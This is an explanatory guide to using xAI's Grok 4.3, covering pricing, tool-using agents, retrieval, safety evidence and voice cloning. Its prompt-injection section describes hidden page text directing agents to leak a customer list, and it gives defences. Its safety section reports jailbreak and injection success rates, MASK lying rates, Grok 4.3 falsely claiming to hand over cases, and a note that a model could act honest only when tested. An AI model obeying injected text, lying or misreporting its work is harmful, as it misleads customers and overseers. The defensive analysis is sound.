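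Low construction costs may have helped. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* cites an early draft of the S-1 in which the first two Colossus 2 clusters cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry norm. SpaceX removed that figure from the later version, so it deserves some caution.

Spare capacity is a weaker explanation for keeping the price low now, because xAI could rent the chips to someone else. Google's lease gives a rough idea of what each one could earn:

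- $920 million ÷ 110,000 chips = $8,364 per chip per month
- $8,364 ÷ 730 hours = $11.46 per chip per hour

At Grok 4.3's output price of $2.50 per million tokens, a chip would have to generate about 1,270 tokens a second to bring in the same amount. If customers also paid the full rate for ten input tokens per output token, it would need to generate only about 210 a second. Each customer receives around 69 tokens a second, so the lower figure equals about three simultaneous replies per chip. A large model runs on several chips at once, but a server also handles many customers at once. Grok 4.3's price could therefore be profitable, but xAI hasn't published the figures needed to confirm this.

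The leases have changed SpaceX's finances. In 2025, its AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of about twice that. In the second quarter of 2026, the division took in $2.6 billion, almost all from renting out chips (The Next Web, *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*). In the third quarter, it took in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

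*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting out computing power now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That is probably slightly overstated, because the entire AI division, which also includes Grok, Cursor and the social network X, made up 52% of third-quarter revenue. But the article also describes SpaceX as no longer treating its chips as spare. Musk has told engineers that wasting them is a firing offense, and has set aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

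#### A smaller model

A smaller model costs less to run because it needs less computing power for each token. Musk has described Grok 4.5 as three times the size of its predecessor, and it costs 1.6 times as much as Grok 4.3 for input and 2.4 times as much for output. These prices are consistent with Grok 4.3 being cheap because it was small.

Two other prices fit poorly with the idea that a lower price means a smaller model. Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 but costs the same. xAI also cut the price of Grok 4.20 to match Grok 4.3's while still selling the March version, so the saving can't have come from shrinking the model. xAI may have found a more efficient way to run it or accepted a lower margin.

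Since xAI can evidently change a price without changing the model, a business that sells a fixed-price product built on Grok 4.3 should check that it would still make money at $2 and $6. The company in the earlier example would need to budget $260 a month instead of $150.

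## Building an agent with the built-in tools

Grok 4.3 can search the web, X and a customer's documents, and run Python code, within one API request. xAI runs these tools on its own servers, so a developer can build a research agent without setting up a search engine or a place to run code. However, the model determines how many searches it runs, and the tool fees can easily exceed the cost of the tokens. The research task priced below costs about 45 cents, of which 30 cents pays for posts from X.

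### How the loop works

Suppose a retailer wants a briefing on a supplier's product recall. It sends Grok 4.3 a single request, and the following happens:

1. The request gives the question and lists the tools the model may use, such as web search, X search and code execution.
2. The model decides whether it can answer yet. If not, it writes one or more tool calls, such as a web search for the recall notice.
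3. xAI's servers run the search.
4. The results join the context, so the model can read them at the next step.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. The model might open the notice, look for customers' posts on X, and then run a short program to work out what share of the stock is affected.
6. Once it has enough information, the model writes the briefing, and the API returns it with the addresses of the sources.

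xAI's *Tool Usage Details* defines one pass through steps 2 to 4 as a turn. The model can make several calls in the same turn. Because every turn resends the conversation, the input token count for the request is the sum of all these prompts, though much of that text can come from the cache.

xAI's current examples mostly use Grok 4.7, but the May version of xAI's *Overview* showed Grok 4.3 using web search, X search and code execution together.

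By default, the developer can see which tool calls the model made but not what they returned. xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests* explains how to request the results. Seeing them is useful in testing, because a wrong answer could come from an unreliable page or from the model misreading a reliable one. The Responses interface has no option to return X search results, so checking those requires xAI's own Python library.

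### Function calling

A built-in search can't find how many of the recalled items are in the retailer's warehouse. The developer can write a function for this, perhaps named `get_stock`, and include its name, what it does and what information it needs in the request. When the model needs a stock figure, it returns a structured request with the product code. The retailer's own software looks up the number and sends it back, so the model can continue without connecting to the database itself.

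xAI's *Function Calling* allows up to 200 tools in a request and lets developers combine built-in tools with their own. Built-in tools run immediately, while a call to the developer's function pauses the work until the developer's software replies. That pause is a good place for a safety check. The software can refuse an order above a certain amount, for example, or ask an employee to approve it.

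Developers who use Grok 4.3 through a cloud provider may have only function calling. AWS lists tool calling for the model on Bedrock but doesn't mention xAI's web or X search, so a team using Bedrock may need to supply its own search service.

### What each tool costs

The table shows xAI's fees as of October 2026. Token charges are extra.

| Tool | Fee |
|---|---|
| Web search | $5 per 1,000 calls |
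| X search | $5 per 1,000 posts and $10 per 1,000 user profiles |
| Python code execution | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Search in attached files | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Search in document collections | $2.50 per 1,000 calls |
| Image generation | The image model's own price, from $0.02 per image |
| Viewing images and videos found on the web or X | Tokens only |
| Remote tool servers | Tokens only |

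Calls that fail are free, although the model still uses tokens to write them and to decide what to try next.

#### Web search

The web search tool finds pages and opens them. xAI counts both actions as web search, so opening a page appears to cost the same half cent as searching. A developer can restrict the tool to up to five domains or exclude up to five, but not both in one request, according to xAI's *Web Search*. The retailer could limit it to the supplier's site and the safety regulator's. The model can also examine images on the pages it opens if the developer turns on that option.

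#### X search

The model can search X by keyword or meaning, look for users, and fetch a post with its replies. According to xAI's *X Search*, developers can set a date range and name up to 20 accounts to include or exclude. These filters don't apply when the model fetches a thread, so replies from other accounts can still appear.

xAI changed the price of X search on September 21, 2026. Before that, it charged $5 per 1,000 searches, however many posts each one returned, and AWS Marketplace's *Grok API* listing showed that rate in May. xAI now charges for every post and profile. One of its sample usage records has two searches that fetched 44 posts and three profiles:

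- Old price: 2 × $0.005 = $0.01
- New price: (44 × $0.005) + (3 × $0.01) = $0.25

The same work costs 25 times as much. Quoted posts and every post in a fetched thread count toward the total, and a post that appears in two searches counts twice. Estimates of X search costs made before late September are therefore probably far too low.

#### Python code

Language models can make mistakes in arithmetic, so it is safer to have Grok 4.3 write a program for any calculation that matters. xAI's *Code Execution Tool* runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with common Python libraries for statistics, tables and charts. The sandbox has no internet access, so the program's data has to come from the prompt, an attached file or another tool's results. xAI clears the sandbox after each request.

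#### Remote tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for software to offer tools to AI models. A project-management software company, for example, might run an MCP server with tools for reading and editing tasks. The developer puts the server's address in the request, and xAI's servers connect to it. xAI charges only for the tokens, though the server's owner may charge its own fees.

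The model gets every tool unless the developer lists the permitted ones, and the tool descriptions use input tokens. xAI's *Remote MCP Tools* recommends allowing only the necessary tools, such as read-only ones.

### Searching documents

Developers can give Grok 4.3 documents by attaching files to a conversation or by building a collection, a permanent store that the model can search in many conversations.

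Attaching a file turns on file search automatically. xAI's *Files* gives a limit of 512 MB per file, and follow-up questions can use the file without another upload. It lists Grok 4.20, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as examples of models that support the feature but does not mention Grok 4.3, so it makes sense to test the feature with Grok 4.3 before building on it.

Collections suit larger archives. As of April, xAI's *Collections* listed limits of 100 MB per file and 100 GB in total. It also states that xAI doesn't train models on the stored documents. Storage costs $0.10 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) per day, so a 10-gibibyte archive costs about $30 a month even if nobody searches it.

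#### How retrieval works

An archive may be far too long for the model's context window. Retrieval solves this by finding the most relevant passages and giving the model only those. In a collection, it works like this:

1. xAI extracts the text of each document, including scanned pages, and splits it into short passages.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
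3. When the model searches, xAI converts the search phrase in the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers.
4. The model reads those passages and either answers or searches again.

An employee who asks "Can I bring my dog to work?" can find a rule that animals may not enter the building, even though the two share no important words.

Retrieval can go wrong when a passage makes no sense alone. "The notice period is 30 days" is useless if the passage doesn't identify the contract. xAI lets developers add details such as the document's title to every passage, which should help. Retrieval is also a poor way to find contracts that lack a termination clause, because a search only finds text that exists.

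For a single manual, it may be better to skip retrieval and put the whole text in the prompt. In the earlier pricing example, giving the model the full cached manual cost one cent per question, the same as four collection searches.

#### One question, thirteen searches

xAI's *Collections Search Tool* includes an example in which the model answers a question about Tesla's vehicle production from two company filings. It searched the collection 13 times. At Grok 4.3's current prices, the request would cost:

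- New input: 205,747 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.257
- Cached input: 177,518 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.036
- Output: 4,658 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.012
- Searches: 13 × $0.0025 = $0.033
- Total: $0.337

The searches themselves were cheap. Most of the cost came from the text they added to the prompts.

The total might also be higher, because xAI doubles its rates above 200,000 input tokens and its price list doesn't specify whether that threshold applies to each prompt or to their sum. The input here adds up to 383,265 tokens across many shorter prompts. If the threshold applies to the sum, the request would cost $0.64. A developer can find out by comparing the exact charge in the usage record with both figures.

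The example also shows why citations need checking. The answer quotes a filing from the third quarter of 2025, but both uploaded files have 2024 in their names. The files may be misnamed. To check, a reader would have to open the filing and search for the sentence, because the citations identify only a file and not a page or passage.

### Example: the recall briefing

Suppose the retailer's agent makes eight web searches, fetches 60 posts from X and runs code twice. The tools cost:

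- Web searches: 8 × $0.005 = $0.04
- X posts: 60 × $0.005 = $0.30
- Code runs: 2 × $0.005 = $0.01
- Total for tools: $0.35

The agent makes these calls over four turns and then writes its answer, so the model processes five prompts. If the first has 10,000 tokens and each turn adds another 10,000, the prompts contain 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 tokens, or 150,000 in total. Only 50,000 of those are new. The other 100,000 repeat earlier text and can come from the cache. With 7,000 tokens of output, including reasoning, the tokens cost:

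- Cached input: 100,000 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0200
- New input: 50,000 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0625
- Output: 7,000 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0175
- Total for tokens: $0.10

The briefing costs $0.45, two-thirds of which is for X posts. Under the old pricing, it would have cost about $0.17 if three searches had returned the 60 posts.

The easiest way to save money is therefore to fetch fewer posts. Fetching 20 posts instead of 60 would cut the bill to about 25 cents. Batch processing would save only about two cents, because xAI's discount applies to tokens, not tool fees. For the same reason, the choice of model matters less here than for plain text requests. Grok 4.7 would cost $0.54 for the same calls and tokens, only 20% more, and could be cheaper if it needed fewer searches.

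Long tasks cost more because the repeated input grows quickly. If the agent took nine turns instead of four, with the same 10,000 tokens added each time, the total input would rise from 150,000 tokens to 550,000. The input cost would rise from about 8 cents to 22 cents with caching, or from 19 cents to 69 cents without it. In May, xAI added a feature that shortens a long conversation for use in later requests, which should help with agents that run for many turns.

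### Making spreadsheets, PDFs and slides

The Grok app can make finished files, but Grok 4.3 on the API returns only text. Launch coverage didn't always make this distinction. For example, Build Fast with AI described the April beta producing downloadable PDFs, spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, but that was in the app.

Subscribers can also use Grok inside office software. Roboin's *xAI brings Grok to PowerPoint* (2026) describes an add-in that builds slides from an outline, makes charts, and can draw on recent emails or files in SharePoint and Google Drive. The add-in is free to install but requires a paid Grok plan. xAI has released similar tools for Word and Excel, and Google Workspace lists an add-on for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides.

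Developers using the API can have the model supply the content in a fixed format and let ordinary software make the file:

| File | What the model returns | What the developer's software does |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Column names and rows | Writes the file and adds formulas for the totals |
| PDF | Headings and paragraphs | Applies the company's layout and converts it |
| Slides | A title, points and speaker notes for each slide | Fills in a template |

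If the agent should create files partway through a longer task, the developer can give it a function that creates them. Either way, the company controls the design, and the spreadsheet's totals don't depend on the model's arithmetic.

The code execution tool runs Python, which can create all three types of file, but xAI's guide to the tool describes no way to download a file from the sandbox. It is therefore safer to use the tool for the calculations and make the file elsewhere.

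### What can go wrong

#### Too many calls

A developer who writes as tanxy found that the model would search X three times when one search was enough. Repeated searches now cost more, because xAI charges again for posts it has already returned.

The main control is the `max_turns` setting. xAI suggests one or two turns for a quick lookup, three to five for ordinary research, and ten or more for deep research. If the developer leaves it out, xAI applies its own unpublished limit.

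The setting limits turns, not calls, so a single turn can still include many searches. It also has no effect on a loop that the developer's software runs for its own functions, according to the documentation from Pydantic, which makes a Python library for building agents. That loop needs a separate limit. Narrower filters on X accounts and dates reduce the number of posts fetched, and the `x_posts_fetched` count in each response shows whether the filters are working.

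Automatic retries can also add to the bill. Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search*, a guide for its agent software, shows a setup that waits 180 seconds for a response and retries twice. If xAI had already finished the search when the request timed out, the customer could pay for the same posts again.

As a last resort, customers who pay in advance can cap their automatic top-ups for the month. xAI warns them when they have used 80% of that limit. If they reach the limit and their credit runs out, every program on the account may stop.

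When an agent reaches its turn limit, it answers with whatever it has found so far. That answer may read as confidently as finished research, so the prompt should ask the model to list anything it could not confirm.

#### Old or false information

If a joke account posts that the recall covers every product the supplier makes, Grok 4.3 may repeat the claim in its briefing with a citation, which proves only that someone posted it. The retailer could have the model take facts about the recall only from the regulator's and supplier's websites and use X only for customers' reactions.

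Old posts are a similar problem. The date filter can exclude them, but it accepts only dates in the form 2026-09-28. xAI ignores dates in any other format, including those with a time attached, so the search covers all dates without the developer noticing. The end date is exclusive, so searching September 28 alone requires a range from September 28 to September 29.

An answer with no citations is especially suspect, because the search may have found nothing and the model could then be relying on its older training data.

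#### Doing nothing

An agent can also do too little, as in the vending-machine simulation where Grok 4.3 sat idle for days. In a single request, the signs are an answer made without any tool calls, or a statement that the model has done something with no matching call in the record.

Setting `tool_choice` to "required" forces the model to call at least one tool. In a loop run by the developer's software, it is best to use this setting only for the first request, because a model that must always call another tool can't finish. The software should confirm a refund before telling the customer about it, as with handovers to staff.

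#### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, an X post or a document. The model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text in the same context and may not keep them apart. For example, someone could put white text on a white page telling AI agents to look up their company's customer list and include it in the address of the next page they open. If an agent obeys, the owner of that next page's website receives the list without having to break into the company's systems.

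The possible damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can only search the web might write a misleading briefing. One that can also read private records could leak them, and one that can issue refunds could lose money directly. Testing can show how often a model resists these attacks, but one successful attack may cause harm, so the developer should also limit what a deceived model could do.

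Several of the controls described above help with this:

- **Restrict what the model reads.** Limiting web search to trusted domains keeps out most hostile pages and stops the model from opening an attacker's site. The filter on X accounts is weaker, since anyone can reply to a trusted account and the model can still fetch the replies.
- **Separate reading from private data.** One request can research the recall on the web with no access to company records. A second can combine the findings with stock figures but have no web access. The first should return short fields in a fixed format, such as a product code and a date, because free text could carry the hidden instructions across.
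- **Allow only the tools the task needs.** On a remote tool server, that often means read-only tools.
- **Require approval for actions.** OpenAI's API has an approval step for calls to remote tool servers, but xAI's didn't support it as of March. Developers who want one can put payments, emails and deletions behind their own functions, where their software can wait for an employee to agree.
- **Be careful with images in answers.** If a program loads images automatically, an injected image address could send private data to an attacker as soon as the answer appears. The program can avoid this by loading images only from approved sites.

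The Grok app's add-ons carry the same risk. The PowerPoint add-in can search the web and change the open presentation, according to Microsoft Marketplace. The Google add-on asks for permission to view, edit, create and delete all of a user's Google Docs. A company worried about hidden instructions may prefer to try the Google add-on first on an account with no sensitive documents.

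## Checking the safety evidence before deployment

The clearest public evidence on Grok 4.3's safety comes from Microsoft, which found it less safe than other models Microsoft sells directly on Azure. A search found no safety report on the model from xAI itself. The next best evidence is xAI's reports on the models before and after it. In the most worrying result, a third of the prompt injection attacks in one test succeeded against Grok 4.20. A business that plans to use Grok 4.3 in a product for customers, or give it access to tools, will need to run its own tests.

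### Microsoft's warning

Microsoft offers Grok 4.3 on Azure in preview. On the model's catalogue page, Microsoft warns that Grok 4.3 is more likely than the other models it evaluated to produce hateful, sexual or violent content, or content that glorifies self-harm. It also warns that the model is easier to jailbreak, that is, to get past its safety training with a specially written prompt.

The warning shows that Grok 4.3 did worse than other models in the catalogue, but it doesn't include failure rates or explain how Microsoft ran the tests. Microsoft refers customers to a benchmark tab and a comparison chart for the figures, which are a good starting point for anyone considering the Azure version.

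Microsoft requires Grok 4.3 customers to add safety instructions to their prompts and to use Azure AI Content Safety, a service that filters harmful text. Microsoft warns that even these measures will probably not remove all the risks.

### The missing model card

A model card, or system card, is a developer's report on how a model performed in capability and safety tests. Microsoft's page refers readers to an xAI card for Grok 4.3. The search found xAI cards for Grok 4, 4.1, 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6, but none for Grok 4.3, even though xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to provide one for each of its frontier models.

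A Grok 4.3 model card may still exist. Microsoft's description of Grok 4.3 matches the opening of the Grok 4.20 card almost word for word, so Microsoft may have copied it from a Grok 4.3 card that xAI wrote from the same template, or adapted the older card. A business customer can ask xAI for the document. AWS has a page it calls a model card for Grok 4.3, but the page gives specifications such as regional availability.

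xAI has published cards late before. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without one, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20. Grok 4.5 also launched without a card, according to Forkast, but xAI published one within a week. The wait for a Grok 4.3 card has already been longer than either of those delays.

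### What xAI's cards measure

The table shows the main safety tests in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Lower scores are better on all of them.

| Behavior | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Several thousand prompts in six languages, with and without jailbreaks | Share that the model answers |
| Refusing harmful tasks | AgentHarm, which asks an agent to commit fraud, cybercrime or harassment | Share that the model carries out |
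| Resisting prompt injection | AgentDojo, which tries to hijack an agent while it works | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Honesty under pressure | MASK, which gives the model a reason to lie | Share of questions on which it lies |
| Sycophancy | Questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer | Share of answers that change |

For the harmful requests, a second AI model decides whether Grok helped or refused.

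MASK is the least obvious of these tests, because it has to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. It works in three steps:

1. The model gets a question in a situation that encourages a false answer. For example, its instructions might be to promote a vitamin brand, and a customer asks whether vitamin C cures colds.
2. The model gets the same question in a neutral setting, which shows what it believes.
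3. The test compares the two answers. If the model says "no" in the neutral setting and "yes" to the customer, it has lied.

The dishonesty rate is:

questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief ÷ all questions

Dodging the customer's question doesn't count as a lie, so a low rate of lies doesn't mean that the model told the truth every time.

### Results for other Grok models

The results below are for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5, not Grok 4.3. The Grok 4.1 figures are with reasoning on and come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The Grok 4.5 figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026).

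| Test | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 7% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Harmful requests answered after a jailbreak | 2% | 0–1% | 0.73% |
| AgentHarm tasks carried out | 14% | 30% | Not reported |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 5% | 33% | Not reported |
| Lies on MASK | 49% | 27% | 0.67% (graded differently) |
| Sycophancy | 19% of answers changed | 4% of answers changed | 0.01% drop in accuracy |

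Grok 4.20 refused nearly every harmful request in a chat, but when it had tools, it carried out twice as many harmful tasks as Grok 4.1, and prompt injection worked on it more than six times as often. xAI doesn't mention either change. It compares Grok 4.20 with older models on honesty and sycophancy but not on these two tests, so readers can see the decline only by comparing the two models' cards. Different test settings could account for some of the decline.

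Grok 4.20 also followed harmful instructions from developers more often than Grok 4.1. In an automated audit, it cooperated with misuse in 32% of scenarios where the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged it, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributed the increase to the model becoming better at following system prompts. The increase matters most to companies that let their own customers write the system prompt, such as platforms for building chatbots.

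Grok 4.3 came out about three weeks after xAI published that card, and xAI promotes it for tool use and following instructions. It would be unwise to assume that xAI had fixed these weaknesses by then. The Grok 4.5 card has no prompt injection test, so it doesn't show whether xAI fixed them.

The drop in the measured rate of lying, from 27% to 0.67%, is mostly uninterpretable because xAI changed the grading. For Grok 4.5, it stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, but nobody can tell how much of the drop it caused.

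#### How far to trust the cards

xAI has made mistakes in its cards, though it has also admitted them. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that the refusal results in earlier cards covered only the English prompts. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes corrections to four results, among them MASK, made five days after publication.

A good score on a set of prepared jailbreaks also doesn't show whether a model's safeguards will hold against someone who keeps trying. Grok 4.5 complied with fewer than 1% of harmful prompts in xAI's jailbreak test, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that outside testers got past its safeguards against high-risk misuse for under $300. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed the outside test, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up.

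### xAI's safety framework and its critics

When Grok 4.3 came out, xAI's release decisions fell under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30. It set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- It must lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions.
- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

Without the card, an outsider can't check whether Grok 4.3 met either limit.

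Both limits dated from an August 2025 version of the framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized that version soon after it appeared, mainly objecting that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of an AI system causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. This is a strong objection, because MASK shows whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, and a model with harmful goals of its own could pass by being honest whenever it suspected a test. MASK is still quite relevant to an ordinary business, because a sales chatbot's instructions can create the same pressure to lie.

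The limit was also so generous that Grok 4.1 passed with a dishonesty rate of 49%. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, had a rate of 71.9%, according to its model card. xAI still released it, about a week after the August framework, on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant.

AI Lab Watch noted at the time that xAI had not replied. The December version kept both limits, but xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, doesn't mention MASK or set any numerical limit. Instead, xAI commits to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This change removes the limit that critics disliked but leaves outsiders with less to check. In August, xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge, but the framework doesn't state those thresholds.

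The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F in July and ranked it seventh of nine companies. Seven outside experts grade the companies for the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because it had no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. They considered evidence only up to June 3, which predates the new framework. The grade also covers the whole company, so it is a better guide to how xAI might handle a future problem than to how Grok 4.3 will answer a customer.

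### Earlier incidents

The most serious incidents involved images. The Future of Life Institute reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated sexual abuse images of children on a large scale, and that people had used it to digitally undress others, including minors. Grok 4.3 returns only text on the API, so it can't make such images itself, but developers who give it xAI's image generation tool take on this risk.

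In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed the instructions it had given the bot, not the underlying model. When Grok 4 behaved badly after its launch that month, xAI again changed its prompts, according to Nolan.

These incidents occurred in xAI's consumer products before Grok 4.3 existed, so they are not evidence that the API model would do the same. But a fix made in a consumer app's prompt may not protect API customers, since they write their own prompts. Microsoft's evaluation of Grok 4.3 is more direct evidence. It found higher risks of hateful and sexual content, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to how xAI sets up its apps.

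### What to test

The right tests depend on what the program does. A tool that sorts invoices for three employees needs much less testing than a public chatbot. These five cover the main gaps in the evidence:

- **Prompt injection.** Plant instructions in the kinds of material the agent will read, using fake data, and count how often it obeys.
- **Harmful requests.** Write requests that would embarrass or endanger this particular business, in every language its customers use. Include long conversations, because the Grok 4.20 card tested refusals only with single messages.
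- **Honesty.** Ask the sales chatbot questions to which the true answer would lose the sale, and compare its replies with the product information.
- **Sycophancy.** Ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a confident mistake, such as "I have 60 days to return this, right?" when the limit is 30.
- **Unnecessary refusals.** Try ordinary requests that merely sound dangerous. A veterinary vaccine company should be especially careful, because xAI described filters that block help with methods such as genetically modifying animal pathogens. The 2025 framework allows exceptions for some vetted customers.

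Agents also need a check for false reports of finished work, since Grok 4.3 sometimes told customers it was handing over their case and then didn't. The problem persisted in the next model, Grok 4.5. In xAI's own test, 84% of Grok 4.5's reports about its work were completely true, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The tests should use the same reasoning effort as the finished program, because this setting can affect safety results. Turning reasoning off lowered Grok 4.1's AgentHarm rate from 14% to 4% but raised its sycophancy rate from 19% to 23%.

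#### How many tests are enough?

If a model passes every test, a simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of tests

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The rule assumes that the test cases resemble what the program will face. Real attackers adapt, so the true rate for prompt injection could be higher. xAI charges five cents for a blocked request, so testing 300 harmful prompts would cost at most $15 in these fees.

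High-stakes work needs human oversight even if the model passes these tests. xAI warned in its model cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 against using either model for autonomous decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight. The same caution applies to Grok 4.3, even though Amazon recommends it for some legal and financial work.

### Why a hosted version may behave differently

A business should test the model on the service it plans to use, because the same model can behave differently on Azure and on xAI's API. Safety filters are the most likely reason. xAI says that Grok 4.6 has extra filters on only some of the services that offer it, and the same may be true of Grok 4.3. On xAI's API, a separate check can block a request before the model responds. Azure customers have to use Microsoft's filter, which may block different content.

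The limits differ too. Microsoft allows a context window of 200,000 tokens but only 8,192 tokens of output, so a long answer that reaches the output limit could lose a warning at the end. Google also offers the model only in preview, and either company could change its version before full release. Oracle may run the model on its own service or call an outside one, depending on the region. A customer with strict rules about where its data goes should find out which applies before sending real records.

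## Making and using a cloned voice

Cloning a voice with Custom Voices takes a few minutes and costs nothing beyond xAI's normal charge for text to speech, which was $4.20 per million characters when the service launched and $15 by October 2026. There is little evidence about the quality of the clones. One reporter was impressed by a copy of their own voice, but the published blind listening tests of xAI's speech cover only its ready-made voices.

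### How a model copies a voice

Text to speech systems used to need hours of recordings from one speaker and a round of training for each new voice. Many newer systems need only a short sample, because they treat it as the start of a recording to continue. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team at Microsoft, described an influential example called VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. VALL-E can imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio:

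1. A codec, a program that compresses sound, turns the sample into audio tokens. It divides each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight numbers, so three seconds become 1,800 numbers.
2. The model receives these tokens, the words spoken in the sample, and the new words to say.
3. It predicts the audio tokens that should come next. Speakers rarely change halfway through a recording, so the likeliest continuation is in the same voice.
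4. The codec turns the new tokens back into sound.

The model learned to clone voices beforehand, from 60,000 hours of English speech by about 7,000 people. Cloning another voice doesn't change the model, because the sample is only part of the input, much like a document in a prompt to Grok 4.3.

With this method, VALL-E copied the emotion and acoustics of the sample as well as the voice, so speech cloned from a recording made in an echoing room would echo too.

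xAI has not published its own method. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), an announcement from December, states that the company trained its own tokenizer and audio models from scratch. That would fit a system like VALL-E but doesn't prove that xAI built one. The short processing time rules out lengthy training for each speaker, although xAI could still make small adjustments to a model in that time.

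### Making the voice

Custom Voices is open to customers in the United States, except in Illinois. They create voices in the console, the website where they manage their xAI accounts:

1. The speaker reads a passphrase aloud. The example on xAI's product page is six unrelated words.
2. The speaker records up to two minutes of speech. The reporter who tried the service for VentureBeat had to read several unrelated passages of dialogue.
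3. xAI checks that both recordings come from the same person and processes the voice.
4. The new voice appears in the console. Its three-dot menu has an option to copy the voice ID, which is eight lowercase letters and digits.
5. The developer puts that ID in requests for text to speech or live conversation.

xAI's pages disagree about whether the speaker can use an existing recording. SpaceXSI's announcement rules it out, but xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio*, the product page, offers uploading as an alternative to recording in the browser. Anyone planning to pay for a studio session should first try uploading a rough recording.

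#### How much to record

The table separates the recording lengths from the processing time.

| Figure | What it means |
|---|---|
| No minimum | xAI accepts a clip of any length up to the maximum |
| 30 seconds | Shorter clips may lack detail |
| About 1 minute | The length suggested in the launch announcement |
| 90–120 seconds | The length recommended in the developer guide for the best results |
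| 120 seconds | The maximum; xAI rejects anything longer |
| Under 2 minutes | The time xAI says it needs to verify the speaker and produce the voice |

The developer guide is the better source here because it gives a reason, which is that a longer clip contains more variety in rhythm and intonation for the clone to copy. A clip of about 110 seconds would provide plenty of material and leave a small margin below the limit.

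#### How to record

According to SpaceXSI's guide, the clone picks up the speaker's delivery as well as the sound of the voice. If the speaker sounds flat or is obviously reading from a script, the clone will sound that way too.

The recording should therefore resemble the finished product. For a support agent, xAI suggests recording a realistic exchange with a greeting, some troubleshooting and a sign-off. For an audiobook, the speaker should read a few paragraphs at the intended pace. A company that needs both could record the same person twice and keep two voices, since extra voices are free.

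The clone also copies faults in the recording:

- Air conditioning, fans and music become part of the voice, so the room should be silent and only one person should speak.
- Hard walls produce an echo. A small room with soft furniture is better.
- The letters "p" and "b" can cause a thump when a puff of air hits the microphone. A pop filter, a screen that goes in front of it, prevents this.
- Phone earbuds work but add noticeable noise. A good USB microphone is enough.

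xAI recommends an uncompressed WAV file in mono, with 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample. It also accepts MP3, M4A and several other compressed formats, but compression can leave flaws that the clone reproduces. There is little reason to compress the file anyway, because two minutes in the recommended format take up less than 6 MB. Recording at a higher sample rate doesn't help either, since xAI reduces it to 24,000.

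### Using the voice

A custom voice works wherever a built-in voice does. For an audiobook, the developer's software sends the text, the language and the voice ID, and receives an audio file. It can also stream the audio as xAI generates it. For live calls, the developer sets the voice at the start of the session. Older tutorials call this live service the Voice Agent API, but xAI renamed it Speech to Speech in July, according to Tech Dev Notes.

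OpenRouter's *xAI* (2026), a listing on a marketplace for AI models, gives a limit of 15,000 characters per request, so longer texts need to be split. A ten-hour audiobook would need at least 33 requests. Splitting at paragraph breaks is best because a slight change in tone between two files is less noticeable there.

xAI advertises more than 25 languages for a single clone, so an English speaker doesn't have to record again for Spanish. Tags in the text can add a pause, a laugh or a whisper, or stress a word. A native speaker should listen to each new language before customers hear it, particularly if the voice belongs to a recognizable person.

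Developers creating a voice through the API can label it with details such as age, accent and tone. These labels are descriptions in xAI's guide, and nothing there suggests that changing the tone label from "warm" to "calm" would make the voice calmer. For that, a developer would use a calmer recording or speech tags.

#### Limits and deletion

Each team can keep up to 30 custom voices and ask xAI for more. The voices are private to the team and don't appear in the list of built-in voices, so a program that shows users a menu of voices has to fetch both lists.

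Deleting a voice also deletes the recording it was cloned from. Requests that use the old ID then fail, so a phone agent should have a built-in voice to fall back on.

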